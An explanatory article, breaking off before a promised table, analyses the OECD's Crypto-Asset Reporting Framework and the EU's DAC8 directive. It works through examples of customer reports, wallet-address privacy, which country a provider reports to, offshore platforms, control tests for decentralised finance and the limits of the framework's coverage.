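Suppose someone buys a car with bitcoin worth USD 80,000, and the dealer uses a reporting provider to process the payment. The provider records a transfer to the dealer. If anti-money-laundering law also requires the provider to verify the buyer's identity for this payment, it must treat the buyer as a customer too and record a retail payment. If the car cost USD 40,000, the provider would record only the transfer to the dealer.

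The threshold applies to each transfer, and the definition doesn't mention instalments. Two payments of USD 40,000 for the same car might therefore both fall below it. The OECD had asked during the consultation how to stop people from splitting payments this way.

### One customer's report

During the year, the woman in Japan does four things on the UK exchange:

- She buys 2 BTC for £100,000.
- She swaps 0.5 BTC, worth £30,000, for ether, another widely traded crypto-asset.
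- She sells 0.25 BTC for £16,000.
- She moves 1 BTC, worth £65,000, to her private wallet.

If she pays no fees and ether costs £2,000 at the time of the swap, the exchange fills in these lines:

| Line in the report | Transactions | Units | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin: purchases for official currency | 1 | 2 | £100,000 |
| Bitcoin: sales for official currency | 1 | 0.25 | £16,000 |
| Bitcoin: disposals for another crypto-asset | 1 | 0.5 | £30,000 |
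| Ether: acquisitions for another crypto-asset | 1 | 15 | £30,000 |
| Bitcoin: other transfers out | 1 | 1 | £65,000 |
| Bitcoin: transfers to addresses not known to belong to a provider or financial institution | Not reported | 1 | £65,000 |

The withdrawal to her private wallet seems to belong in both of the last two lines. This isn't explicit in the OECD's commentary, but it follows from the wording. The rule on outgoing transfers excludes sales, swaps and large retail payments because they have their own lines, but not withdrawals to private wallets, which the commentary gives as an example of a transfer. The tax authority must therefore not add the two lines together, or she will appear to have withdrawn all 2 BTC she bought.

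She still has 0.25 BTC on the exchange, but the exchange doesn't report it because providers report transactions, not balances. The Japanese authority could work out the figure by subtraction only if it knew her account was empty at the start of the year. If she leaves the bitcoin untouched, the exchange will have nothing to report about it in later years either.

### What the tax authority can work out

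Assume that the swap for ether counts as a sale for tax, that the authority calculates gains from the average cost of her bitcoin, and that she has never owned any other bitcoin. It can then estimate her gain as follows:

- She paid an average of £100,000 ÷ 2 = £50,000 per bitcoin.
- She disposed of 0.75 BTC for £30,000 + £16,000 = £46,000.
- This 0.75 BTC had cost her 0.75 × £50,000 = £37,500.
- Her gain is £46,000 − £37,500 = £8,500.

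The bitcoin in her private wallet isn't included in the calculation, because moving it there was not a sale. If she reported no gain from crypto-assets on her tax return, the authority has a good reason to contact her.

This works because she bought all of the bitcoin on the same exchange in the same year. Suppose instead that she had bought the 2 BTC elsewhere years ago and sent them to the exchange shortly before trading. The report would show an incoming transfer at that day's market value, but not what she paid. Her gain would be £43,000 if she had paid £4,000 per bitcoin, but only £1,000 if she had paid £60,000. The authority would know that the gain was at most £46,000, and would have to ask her for proof of the purchase price.

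Holdings elsewhere can change her gain even when she bought the bitcoin on the exchange. If she already had 2 BTC in a private wallet that had cost her £20,000 in total, the average cost of all 4 BTC would be £30,000 each. Her gain on the same sales would then be £23,500 instead of £8,500, but the exchange's report would be the same.

The lack of dates causes a separate problem. If a customer buys 1 BTC for £40,000 in January, sells it for £50,000 in February and buys another for £60,000 in March, she has made £10,000 on the sale. But the report gives only the year's totals, which are 2 BTC bought for £100,000 and 1 BTC sold for £50,000. Using the average purchase price, the authority would calculate no gain. It would also struggle to convert the pounds into yen accurately without the date of each trade.

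The report is therefore more useful for showing that a person has something to declare than for calculating the tax. It may give close to the right figure for a customer who only buys and sells on one exchange, but the authority will usually need the customer's own records if she trades often and moves coins between several wallets.

### Why providers do not report wallet addresses

When the customer moves 1 BTC to her private wallet, the Japanese authority learns how much left the exchange but not where it went, because the final rules dropped the draft's option for countries to receive wallet addresses. During the consultation, the OECD also considered including the addresses from which customers received crypto-assets, and asked whether public keys, from which wallet software derives addresses, would be more useful.

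The OECD's text does not give a reason for the change, but the accounting firm EY reports in *OECD publishes final Crypto-Assets Reporting Framework and amendments to Common Reporting Standard* (2022) that no other part of the draft proposal had raised greater concerns about data privacy and proportionality.

The privacy concern comes from the public ledger. Anyone with a customer's bitcoin address can look up every payment into and out of it, whereas someone with a bank account number cannot see the account's payments unless the bank provides them. The bitcoin payments include those from before the customer joined the exchange and those she makes years later, and some will involve other people who have nothing to do with her taxes. Thieves could also use a yearly file that combined bitcoin addresses with names and home addresses to find people with large holdings.

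The draft raised a concern about proportionality because it set no minimum amount. If a country opted in, providers would have had to send it wallet addresses for every reportable customer who withdrew crypto-assets to an outside wallet, whether or not anyone suspected the customer of evading tax.

The yearly report now gives only a total for these transfers, but the OECD still requires providers to collect the wallet addresses and keep them for at least five years in case a tax authority requests them. The exchange therefore has a record linking the customer's name to her wallet, and a thief could steal that record. But it stays with the exchange unless an authority asks for it, instead of being copied each year to tax authorities in two countries.

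Because the yearly file leaves out wallet addresses, tax authorities have to do more work for each customer. With the addresses, Japan could have used software to check thousands of wallets against the public ledger. Instead, an official has to decide that a withdrawal of £65,000 deserves attention, then ask the UK, which has to get the address from the exchange. The total is little help in deciding this, since many honest people move coins to a private wallet for safekeeping. EY expected tax authorities to make more such requests under tax treaties as a result.

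The total is also an imperfect measure of what goes into private wallets, because it includes transfers to another exchange if the provider doesn't recognise the address. Transfers to an exchange the provider does recognise appear only among the other transfers out, even if that exchange is in a country that hasn't adopted the framework and nobody will report what the customer does there.

Even an address doesn't show whether the wallet belongs to the customer or to someone she paid, and she can create new addresses whenever she likes. The draft also had no separate total for these withdrawals, so a country that didn't opt in would have seen them only as part of all outgoing transfers. The final rules give such a country more information than the draft would have.

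The countries that wanted the addresses lost the most, particularly where customers hold their coins for a long time. If the woman in Japan withdrew her bitcoin in 2026 and sold it from the private wallet in 2034, the authority might not take an interest in the wallet until the sale, when the exchange would no longer have to keep the address.

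## Which country a provider reports to, and the problem of offshore platforms

The exchange in the last example reported in the UK because it was a UK business. Many crypto businesses are harder to assign to one country. A company can register on an island, employ its managers in a second country and serve customers in fifty others through a website. The framework therefore has rules on nexus, the link that subjects a provider to a country's reporting requirements.

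The links depend on where the provider is, not on where its customers live, so a provider with customers in many countries usually has to report in only one country. But a platform can serve thousands of people in a participating country without having to report on any of them.

### The four links

Under the OECD's rules, a provider has to carry out the customer checks and report in a country if it has one of four links there. From strongest to weakest, they are:

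1. Tax residence.
2. Incorporation or organisation under the country's laws. The entity must also have legal personality there, or have to file tax returns or other information about its income.
3. Management from the country. Any place of management counts, and a trust can have this link through a trustee who is tax resident there.
4. A regular place of business, which doesn't have to be the main one.

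Only tax residence and a regular place of business can apply to an individual, such as a sole trader.

The OECD added the extra condition on incorporation so that the tax authority could enforce the rules. Legal personality is enough to meet the condition, so a company can have this link even to a territory that doesn't tax companies.

A provider with links to several countries does not have to carry out checks and report in a country where its link is weaker if it does so in a partner jurisdiction where its link is stronger. A partner jurisdiction is one that has equivalent rules and that the other country lists as a partner. A company with an office in a participating country therefore still has to report there if it is tax resident outside the framework or ignores its duties at home.

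If a provider has equally strong links to two participating countries, for example because both treat it as tax resident, it can report to either one and notify the other. A provider with offices in two countries can do the same, but only if it has no stronger link.

### Branches

A branch is a part of a company that a country regulates separately from the company's other offices, but it isn't a separate company. The provider reports the branch's transactions in the branch's country. If that country is a partner jurisdiction, the provider can leave them out of its reports to other countries.

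Every branch also counts as a regular place of business, which matters when the company has no stronger link to a participating country. Suppose a company from outside the framework serves 2,000 customers through its only branch in a participating country and 300,000 through a website run from its home country. According to the OECD's FAQs, its duties in the branch's country cover the transactions of all 302,000 customers.

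The OECD has relaxed this rule for the "first years", while countries join at different times. Unless the branch's country decides otherwise, the company may report only the transactions it carries out through the branch. One likely reason is that its home country may soon join and take over the reporting. In this example, though, the concession leaves out over 99% of the customers. The OECD gives no end date, and its wording doesn't clearly limit the concession to companies whose home countries have promised to join.

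When the concession ends, the company will have a reason to turn the branch into a subsidiary, because the OECD's rules apply to each company in a group separately. The subsidiary would have to report on its own 2,000 customers, but the parent would no longer have a link to the country and would not have to report to it on the other 300,000.

### A company with links to three places

Suppose an exchange is incorporated on an island, has its managers in a city-state and has an office in a third country. Assume that it isn't tax resident anywhere and that all the places that have joined the framework are partner jurisdictions of one another.

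| Which places have joined? | If the office is not a branch | If the office is a branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | No report | No report |
| Office country only | Everything to the office country | Everything to the office country, or only the branch's transactions during the first years |
| Office country and city-state | Everything to the city-state | The branch's transactions to the office country, the rest to the city-state |
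| All three | Everything to the island | The branch's transactions to the office country, the rest to the island |
| Island only | Everything to the island | Everything to the island |

A country where a provider has a branch keeps receiving reports on that branch's transactions even after countries with stronger links to the provider join the framework. A stronger link to one country removes the duty to report in a country with a weaker link, but it doesn't override the separate rule for branches. The temporary concession mentions only branches, so a company with an ordinary office apparently can't use it.

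The ranking doesn't depend on how well a tax authority can supervise the company. When the island joins, the company reports there instead of to the city-state, even if its managers and records are in the city-state and the island's tax authority has only a small staff. France would previously have received reports on the company's French customers from the city-state, but now it needs an agreement with the island to get them.

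### A website with French customers

Suppose a platform is incorporated, managed and tax resident in a country outside the framework, with no offices anywhere else. It has 40,000 customers in France, who all use its website. France takes part in the framework, but the platform has none of the four links to France or to any other participating country, so under the OECD's rules it doesn't have to report on any of these customers.

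The OECD has confirmed that having customers in a country does not by itself give a platform a regular place of business there, but it doesn't explain what else the platform would need to have in the country. A platform with French customers might, for example, advertise in French, pay French influencers, keep euros at a French bank or rent servers in France. None of these is obviously a place of business, and the OECD doesn't mention them in its answer.

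There are good reasons not to count customers as a link. A platform with customers in 60 participating countries would have a link to all of them, and the OECD would need another rule to choose among them. France would also struggle to enforce a reporting duty against a company with nothing in France but customers. But the OECD's approach leaves out the platforms that would suit a tax evader best. France will get data on the 40,000 customers only if the platform's home country joins or the platform acquires a link to some participating country. That link could be an office on another continent, provided that the office's country exchanges data with France and the temporary concession doesn't apply.

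Countries can go further in their own laws. *OECD's latest CARF updates*, a blog post by Taxbit, which sells tax-reporting software, gives Switzerland and Brazil as examples of countries that cover businesses serving local users. Taxbit also concludes more generally that whether the rules apply depends on where users are, not where the provider is based. That may be true of some national laws, but it contradicts the OECD's answer about the framework itself.

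### What the EU's directive adds

DAC8, the EU's version of the framework, adds a link based on authorisation under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), the EU's main law on crypto businesses. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2023/2226* (2023), the text of DAC8, requires covered providers with this authorisation to report in the EU. Other covered providers, called "crypto-asset operators", have to report if they have a branch in a member state or one of the OECD's four links to it.

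Under MiCA, a company may not provide crypto services in the EU unless it is established and authorised in a member state, according to the FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026). The licensing link therefore brings in some foreign companies. MiCA exempts "reverse solicitation", where a customer approaches a foreign company entirely on her own initiative and the company has not advertised to her.

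What happens to the platform with 40,000 French customers therefore depends on how it found them and whether it obeys MiCA:

- If it advertised in France, it needs to establish itself in the EU and obtain authorisation. Once it has done so, it has to report on its French customers.
- If the customers all approached the platform themselves, it doesn't need authorisation. It also has no link to a member state, so it doesn't meet any of DAC8's conditions for reporting.
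- If it advertised without authorisation, it has broken MiCA, but it still doesn't meet DAC8's conditions.

Summaries of DAC8 often suggest a wider reach. Mondaq's *DAC8 and the EU framework for crypto asset tax transparency* describes a single registration system for non-EU providers that offer services in the EU. The European Commission's *DAC8* page advises providers to register if they operate in the EU without MiCA authorisation.

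Two provisions of the directive support this reading because they refer to where an operator's customers live, not where the operator is. Member states must tell the Commission about any operator that has reportable customers in the EU but has failed to register. They can also remove an operator from the register once it no longer has such customers.

The narrower reading fits the rest of the text better. The directive requires an operator to register in a member state where it has a branch or one of the four links, and a platform with none of these has nowhere to register. The Council also refers member states to the OECD's framework for help with interpretation, and that framework doesn't treat having customers in a country as a link on its own. A member state could still write a broader rule into its own law, but the directive doesn't clearly require one.

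#### Registration and sanctions

An operator with links to several member states registers in only one of them. It gives its name, addresses, websites and any taxpayer numbers, and lists the member states where its reportable customers live. The state where it registers then gives it an identification number and informs the other member states.

An operator doesn't have to report in the EU on a customer it already reports in a non-EU country, if that country has a suitable agreement with the customer's member state. Suppose an operator has an office in Ireland and reports in its home country outside the EU. If the home country has an agreement with France but not with Malta, the operator can leave its French customers out of its Irish report but not its Maltese ones.

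If an operator still has not reported after two reminders from the member state where it registered, that state must revoke the registration between 30 and 90 days after the second reminder. The operator can register again only if it gives assurances that it will comply and file any overdue reports.

Registration under DAC8 isn't a licence to trade, so losing it may do an operator little harm in itself. The more serious threat is that member states must take "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" measures against operators that lose their registration or don't register when they should. Member states must also try to coordinate these measures, which can include preventing an operator from doing business in the EU "as a last resort". Each member state sets its own penalties.

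### Reaching a company abroad

A member state can fine a company that has no staff, office or bank account in the EU, but will probably need help from the company's home country to collect the fine. DAC8 requires member states to enforce the rules "within their jurisdiction" but doesn't explain how to keep a foreign website out. Financial regulators have dealt with the same problem under anti-money-laundering law, and the FATF's report on offshore providers describes what they have tried.

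#### Licensing

The FATF's licensing requirement covers only local providers, but countries may extend it to foreign providers that serve their residents. In the FATF's 2025 survey, 80 jurisdictions had a requirement for local providers, and 37 of them extended it to foreign ones.

Some of these countries use the kind of customer test that the OECD's tax rules lack. Argentina, for example, requires a foreign provider to register if it meets any one of several conditions, such as using a web address that ends in ".ar", aiming advertising at residents, or earning more than 20% of its worldwide turnover from them.

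Licensing helps tax authorities most when the provider also has to set up a local business. Singapore licenses only local companies and registered branches of foreign ones, and it requires them to have a resident executive director, a compliance officer based in Singapore and an office that the public can visit. A provider that meets these conditions will have a link to Singapore under the OECD's rules.

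Many offshore providers don't cooperate voluntarily. In 2025 New Zealand's regulator wrote to 20 providers it had identified as serving residents, and 12 argued that its anti-money-laundering rules didn't apply to them because they had no physical presence there. Before the UK extended its financial advertising rules to crypto-assets in 2023, its Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 150 firms, and only 24 replied.

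The FATF (2026) found in July 2026 that countries had made further progress with licensing and enforcement, but that significant gaps remained. It named offshore providers among the risks countries still had to address.

#### Blocking websites and apps

If a provider ignores the regulator, a country can act through the companies that connect the provider to its customers. The UK regulator has issued more than 2,300 alerts about illegal crypto promotions, had more than 1,000 scam websites taken down and sent Apple and Google more than 60 requests to remove apps. India has used a government portal to take down 85 web addresses linked to unregistered providers.

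These figures measure what the authorities did, not how many customers stopped using the platforms. A scam website is also a different target from a working exchange with loyal users. Customers can get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The FATF reports that some offshore providers encourage this.

#### Restricting payments

A country can also bar banks and payment companies from dealing with unlicensed crypto providers. Customers usually need these businesses to use official currency, so a ban makes it harder to put money into an offshore platform or take it out.

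The restrictions need to distinguish between licensed and unlicensed providers. From 2021 to 2023, Nigeria in effect barred its banks from dealing with any crypto business. According to the FATF, this suppressed regulated business and pushed users towards offshore platforms. Nigeria has since introduced licences, and its banks can now check whether a provider has one.

Even a well-targeted restriction can be bypassed, because a customer can buy bitcoin at a licensed exchange and send it to the offshore platform without involving a bank again. In India, offshore platforms have also paid customers through locally registered exchanges.

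This route does leave the tax authority some evidence. Suppose a woman in France buys bitcoin for €20,000 at a French exchange and sends it to an offshore platform. She trades there for a year, then transfers bitcoin worth €50,000 back to the French exchange and sells it there. Under DAC8, the exchange reports the purchase, both transfers and the sale. The French authority won't see the trades in between, but it has good reason to ask how €20,000 became €50,000. It will learn much less if she leaves her profits offshore or spends them from there.

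### Customers hidden behind another company

Some offshore platforms trade through an account at a licensed exchange. The FATF describes an unlicensed platform that posed as a private individual to open an account at an Estonian exchange. The account had so many automated trades that it clearly belonged to a business.

Discovering the deception would not by itself give tax authorities the names of the platform's customers. An exchange normally has to treat the person an agent trades for as its customer. But DAC8 makes an exception if the agent is a reporting provider, presumably because the agent should report on its own customers. An offshore platform can meet the definition of a reporting provider without a link to any country that would make it report. The licensed exchange would then treat the platform as its customer, and nobody would report the platform's own customers.

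Crypto groups can also dispute which of their businesses serves a customer. France's financial intelligence unit, which investigates suspicious transactions, asked a provider based in France about certain customers. The provider replied that other businesses in its global group served them. In several cases, those businesses were in places with weak or no regulation.

Under the OECD's rules, reporting duties would depend on whether the other business was really a branch. A French company must report its own branch's transactions unless the branch reports them in a partner jurisdiction, but it doesn't have to report on the customers of a separate company in the same group. Spain's financial intelligence unit investigated similar claims and found that the supposed branch was an independent company that only processed data.

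### Binance in Japan

Binance launched in 2017 and quickly became the world's largest crypto exchange. It is a useful test case because its position in Japan changed completely. According to the FATF, it served Japanese residents from its global platform without the registration that Japanese law requires. Japan's Financial Services Agency sent it a letter warning it to stop.

Binance bought a registered Japanese exchange, renamed it Binance Japan and moved its Japanese customers there after checking their identities again. By 30 November 2023, it had stopped letting them trade on the global platform. Customers who hadn't moved to Binance Japan could only withdraw their assets.

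The framework was not yet in force, but under its rules, customers in Japan would not have given Binance a link to the country while they were on the global platform. Binance Japan has a clear link because it is a local business.

Even so, the framework would give Japan little new information about these customers, because a Japanese resident who uses Binance Japan is a domestic customer, and no other country has to send Japan her data. Japan's tax authority would have to obtain her records under Japanese law, which is much easier when the company that holds them is in Japan. DAC8 goes further than the OECD's rules by also covering customers who live in the member state where the provider reports.

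The United States relied on criminal law. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in a case that included its failure to register as a money transmitter, and paid over $4.3 billion in penalties. OKX, another large exchange, pleaded guilty in February 2025 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. OKX officially barred US customers, but its staff advised some of them to get round the ban by giving false information. An exchange willing to do that could also help customers lie about their tax residence, so its reports could be inaccurate even if a link to a participating country required it to file them.

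Both exchanges had large businesses to protect, which gave the authorities leverage they may not have over smaller platforms. In Japan, some other exchanges kept operating despite repeated warnings, and in early 2025 the Financial Services Agency asked Apple and Google to remove their apps.

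## When someone controls a decentralised platform

An offshore exchange may ignore a tax authority's letters, but it is still a company with managers and customer records. On a decentralised platform, software does most of an exchange's work, and it can be hard to tell whether anyone is in charge.

Most of this software consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. A swap of ether for a stablecoin might work as follows:

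1. The user opens a website or app, called the front end, and connects a private wallet.
2. The front end shows a price and drafts a transaction.
3. The user signs the transaction with a private key.
4. The blockchain's validators run the smart contract, which adds the ether to a pool of assets and pays the user in stablecoins from the same pool.
5. A fee goes to the people who supplied the pool's assets. The platform's developers or investors sometimes take a share.

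A decentralised platform can work without anyone knowing the user's name. But the front end could collect it at the first step, and a smart contract could reject any wallet whose owner had not passed an identity check. The platform's duty to report depends largely on whether a person or company could introduce such a check.

### The test and the FATF's indicators

Under the OECD's rules, an individual or entity makes a trading platform available "to the extent it exercises control or sufficient influence over the platform" and can therefore carry out the customer checks and report the trades. It doesn't need to hold customers' crypto-assets.

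The reference to carrying out the checks leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers people who have influence over a platform but no practical way to identify its users. It also doesn't specify whether they must already be able to identify users, or whether it is enough that they could do so after changing the software. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, because under the first a team could avoid reporting by never building an identity check.

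The UK's tax authority, HMRC, judges control according to the FATF's anti-money-laundering guidance. The HMRC staff manual page *Assessing Control or Significant Influence* refers to the FATF's 2021 guidance and to worked examples in its 2023 and 2024 updates. The factors in the 2021 guidance include whether someone profits from the platform and whether they can set or change its parameters.

The FATF expanded on these factors in July 2026. The FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) describes control as the ability to take key decisions and lists twelve possible signs of it:

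| Where to look | Subject | Possible sign of control |
|---|---|---|
| On the blockchain | Code | Power to upgrade, pause or shut down the smart contracts |
| | Settings | Power to set fees, rewards or risk limits alone |
| | Outside data | Power to choose or override the price feeds that the software uses |
| | Infrastructure | Exclusive or dominant control of essential keys and contracts |
| | Income | Receiving fees or other payments from the platform |
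| | Access | Power to decide who can use a restricted pool |
| | Votes | Enough voting power to decide outcomes, especially when few people vote |
| Elsewhere | Signatures | Signing for major decisions, holding upgrade keys or arranging custody |
| | Front end | Running or distributing the website or app |
| | Legal entities | Employing the main developers, owning intellectual property or managing the platform's funds |
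| | Development | Setting priorities, controlling releases or running essential services outside the blockchain |
| | Brand | Controlling official messages and documents |

The FATF doesn't weight these signs or say how many are enough. It leaves the criteria to each country, and its report is not binding.

The FATF's list also serves a slightly different purpose from the tax test. It treats significant economic benefit from a platform as a possible sign of control, so an early investor who receives a fixed share of the fees might qualify. But an investor who cannot change the platform's code or website cannot identify its users, and the OECD's wording suggests that such an investor wouldn't have to report.

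### A team that can change the code

The five founders of a hypothetical platform can replace its smart contracts whenever three of them sign. They take 0.05% of every trade and advertise the platform as decentralised.

The founders are probably reporting providers. HMRC's *Making available a trading platform* gives the similar example of an entity that offers software marketed as decentralised, which matches buyers with sellers. HMRC treats the entity as a reporting provider because it still controls the software's parameters and profits from it. The five founders have even more power, since they can rewrite the code. They could restrict trading to wallets whose owners had provided self-certifications.

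Pointing out that they have never used this power wouldn't help the founders, because the FATF's indicator concerns the powers people retain. The indicator also covers secret powers. In the SafeMoon and Forsage frauds, which the FATF (2026) cites in its announcement of the report, the perpetrators secretly kept control of key technical functions and used it to divert investors' assets.

If the founders had only an emergency switch to pause trading during a cyberattack, and had told users so, the FATF says this might or might not indicate control. The switch would let them stop every trade but not find out who was trading, so on its own it probably wouldn't make them reporting providers for tax purposes.

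HMRC treats each member of a group that jointly controls a platform as a reporting provider. One member can do the customer checks for all, as with a broker and a trading platform, but the others remain responsible. A founder who is tax resident in the UK could therefore be liable there for failures by a colleague who lives abroad. The OECD says a country may also let a provider use a third party to file its reports, but the provider remains responsible for them.

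### A company that only runs the website

The company that runs the front end clearly controls the website, and the website counts as a trading platform because it lets users carry out part of an exchange. This is true even if the company has no power over the smart contracts.

The company can also do what the framework requires. It could ask users for self-certifications before drafting their transactions. It already handles the wallet address and the details of each proposed trade, and it could check the public ledger to see whether the trade went through.

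This is probably the best reading of the rules, but some countries may not accept it. The FATF reports that some countries regulate websites that arrange crypto services even if their operators don't directly control the smart contracts. In Japan, a government working group concluded in December 2025 that companies connecting residents to decentralised exchanges may need to check customers' identities.

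The words "to the extent" limit what the company has to report. If 70 of every 100 trades on a platform come through the company's website, it can report those 70. The other users may have used another website or sent their transactions directly to the smart contract. Once the company starts asking for names and taxpayer numbers, more of its users may do the same. Competitors can set up an alternative website fairly easily, because the underlying code is often public and anyone can connect to it.

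The FATF treats aggregators, which compare several decentralised platforms, much as the OECD treats bulletin boards. An aggregator that only shows information may fall outside the FATF's standards, but the standards are more likely to cover one that routes users' orders to the platform with the best price.

### A vote of token-holders

Many platforms issue governance tokens, which let holders vote on changes to the software. The industry calls these holders, as a group, a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A foundation often pays developers and manages the platform's money.

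The Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, warned that the framework could make token-holders report as if they were large exchanges. It gave the examples of Uniswap and Sushiswap, two decentralised exchanges whose token-holders can propose changes. It argued that only large institutions might then keep their tokens, making the platforms less democratic.

The objection has some force because "sufficient influence" has no numerical threshold. But the FATF doesn't treat every voter as a controller. It looks for concentrated holdings and for turnout low enough to let a few people decide. It also disregards ordinary gains and rewards that go to token-holders who have no control.

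Take a platform with 100 million tokens, each carrying one vote. If holders of only 6 million tokens usually vote, an investment fund with 3.5 million can win every time:

- The fund owns 3.5 ÷ 100 = 3.5% of all tokens.
- It casts 3.5 ÷ 6 = 58% of the votes.

A person with 200 tokens has no comparable influence. The fund plausibly controls the platform if the vote can change the code, because the fund could use its majority to introduce identity checks. If the vote only decides which charities receive donations, that majority wouldn't help the fund identify users.

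The foundation may be a more practical choice. A foundation that runs the website, employs the developers and carries out the results of votes can build a reporting system, but one that only awards research grants probably can't. The FATF likewise says the answer depends on how independent a foundation really is from the platform.

Voting power can also shift quickly. The FATF describes attackers who gain control by accumulating governance tokens, sometimes with flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Nobody could collect customers' self-certifications in that time. A yearly reporting duty works best when the same people stay in control for most of the year.

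### Code that nobody can change

Some smart contracts have no upgrade keys, adjustable settings or governance votes, and their author may have stopped working on them years ago. Neither the software nor someone who only wrote it is a reporting provider, so no one has to report trades on a platform that nobody runs.

The FATF calls such platforms "truly decentralised" and places them outside its standards. A platform that somebody controls remains within the standards even if the authorities cannot identify the controller, perhaps because they use a pseudonym. The FATF advises countries that can't enforce the rules on such a platform to treat it in practice as unregulated.

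A tax authority receives no reports from platforms with hidden controllers or from platforms with no controller, but it needs to respond to them differently because an investigation can find a controller only in the first case. The FATF suggests looking for hidden controllers through voting records, the wallets that receive fees, social media posts and, where police have them, private messages.

Trades may still be reported even when no one can change the code. A company that builds a website connecting customers to the code may be a reporting provider, even if the person who wrote the code isn't.

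### Little experience with the test

Few countries have used the FATF's version of the test. According to the FATF's 2026 survey, 26 of 142 jurisdictions had assessed the risks of decentralised finance. Four had introduced licensing or registration for the platforms that FATF standards cover, and two had licensed or registered such a platform. 21 Analytics, a company that sells compliance software, says that only one jurisdiction reported taking enforcement action.

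The FATF is less consistent about another result. Its report says that 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any platform in their territory that met the test, while its announcement says that 132 of 143 had not applied the standards to such platforms. A country with no such platforms would fit the first description without being at fault, although the FATF attributes much of the problem to the difficulty of finding out who controls a platform.

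Tax authorities could start with a small number of platforms, since the FATF estimates that the 20 largest account for over 70% of activity in decentralised finance. It also found that platforms marketed as decentralised often still have centralised features, so the test may apply to more of them than the label suggests.

### Countries can defer the test

The OECD's first FAQs said that decentralised services could be reporting providers. The tax news service RegFollower reported that more detailed guidance was under way. By August 2025, according to KPMG (2025), the OECD was letting countries delay the test for decentralised finance until this guidance appeared.

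The OECD kept the deferral in its December 2025 answers and set no end date. It said the guidance would take account of regulatory developments, including at the FATF. The FATF's July 2026 report is relevant, but it interprets anti-money-laundering standards and doesn't settle who must file tax reports. It is unclear whether the OECD has since issued its own guidance.

It is also unclear which countries are using the deferral, as the OECD doesn't name any in its answers. The UK appears to be applying the test, since HMRC's manual gives instructions and examples without mentioning a delay. This doesn't prove that the UK will enforce the rules against every decentralised platform from the start.

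The deferral applies only to "DeFi arrangements", a term the OECD's answer doesn't define. The five founders who can rewrite their platform's code might claim the deferral because trades run through smart contracts. A tax authority might answer that the platform isn't decentralised, because the founders control it. But to show that they control it, the authority would have to apply much of the test its country has deferred.

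A deferral in one country also affects others, because reporting depends on where the provider is. If the founders have links only to a country that has deferred the test, the UK won't receive reports on their British customers, even though the UK applies the test. If they run the platform through a company that also has an office in the UK, the company would apparently have to report there, since it isn't reporting in a country where it has a stronger link.

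A platform that didn't ask users for their names in 2026 can't easily get them in 2029 from people who have stopped using it, even though their trades remain on the public ledger.

### The United States repeals its rule

The United States tried to avoid the question of who controls a smart contract. In December 2024, the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) completed a rule that treated decentralised finance businesses as brokers if they provided "trading front-end services", such as a website where customers can place orders on a decentralised exchange. From 2027, these businesses would have had to report their customers' identities and the gross proceeds of their sales to the IRS.

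This was simpler than a general test of control, because it is usually easier to find out who runs a website than who can influence a protocol. But it would have missed people who dealt directly with the smart contracts. The industry objected that these companies provide software, don't hold customers' assets and often don't know who their customers are.

Congress repealed the rule under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets it cancel recent regulations, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorises it, so a future administration that wanted similar reporting would probably need Congress to act.

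The repeal didn't affect exchanges that hold customers' assets. Rios (2026) explains in *The Government Just Dropped Its Plan to Track Your Crypto Wallet* that US brokers first reported crypto sales to the IRS for 2025, generally without the purchase cost. For transactions from 2026, they also have to report the cost of some assets. Taxpayers still need their own records for crypto-assets they bought earlier or moved between platforms.

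In July 2025 a White House report advised the Treasury to propose rules for joining the framework, but without new reporting on transactions in decentralised finance. Such an exemption would go further than the OECD's deferral, which is meant to last only until guidance arrives. It would also affect other countries, because a platform run from the United States, with no links elsewhere, wouldn't have to report on its customers in France or Japan.

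#### The withdrawn wallet and mixer proposals

The US government has also dropped two related proposals under anti-money-laundering law. On 5 October 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026) withdrew one on private wallets and another on mixers, which blend different people's coins to hide where they came from. The agency cited public comments and the administration's policy of deregulation.

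Under the December 2020 wallet proposal, according to Rios, banks and money services businesses would have had to collect the name and address of the other party to any transfer above $3,000 involving a private wallet. They would also have had to report to FinCEN once a customer's transfers exceeded $10,000 in 24 hours. Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* described the proposal as officially withdrawn in August 2024, but FinCEN announced the withdrawal two years later.

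Neither withdrawal changed what crypto investors owe in tax or what brokers must report to the IRS. The two proposals never took effect, so the authorities didn't lose any information they had been receiving. The wallet rule would have created records identifying who was on the other side of large transfers, information that the framework's yearly totals don't include.

### How much activity the framework misses

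In August 2026, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that at least $457 billion of potentially taxable activity took place on public blockchains in 2025. Transactions covered by the framework made up only 14% of this, according to The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026).

In dollars, 14% is about $64 billion, which leaves $393 billion in decentralised exchange trades, transfers between individuals, income and payments. The company looked at six blockchains: Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana, Tron, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Crypto Trading and Transfers Reached $457B+ in Past Year* describes the method in more detail. Chainalysis counted three categories:

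- capital gains linked to centralised and decentralised exchanges
- income from mining, staking, lending and gambling
- payments to merchants and between individuals

It assigned some of the activity to countries using direct signs of location, and divided the rest in proportion to where each service was used.

The $457 billion total therefore combines gains, which are only the profit on an asset, with payments, which appear to count at their full value. Someone who spends $1,000 in stablecoins that cost $1,000 has made no gain. The shop may owe tax on its profit, but not on the whole $1,000. The total is not an estimate of taxable profits, let alone of unpaid tax.

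#### Trades inside exchanges

The 14% also leaves out trades that centralised exchanges record only on their own books, because Chainalysis couldn't see them. The framework was mainly designed to report these trades, and Crowdfund Insider notes that it captures most of this activity.

The framework's share of all crypto activity could therefore be much higher, depending on how much taxable activity takes place inside exchanges. The table shows three hypothetical amounts and assumes that the framework captures all of it:

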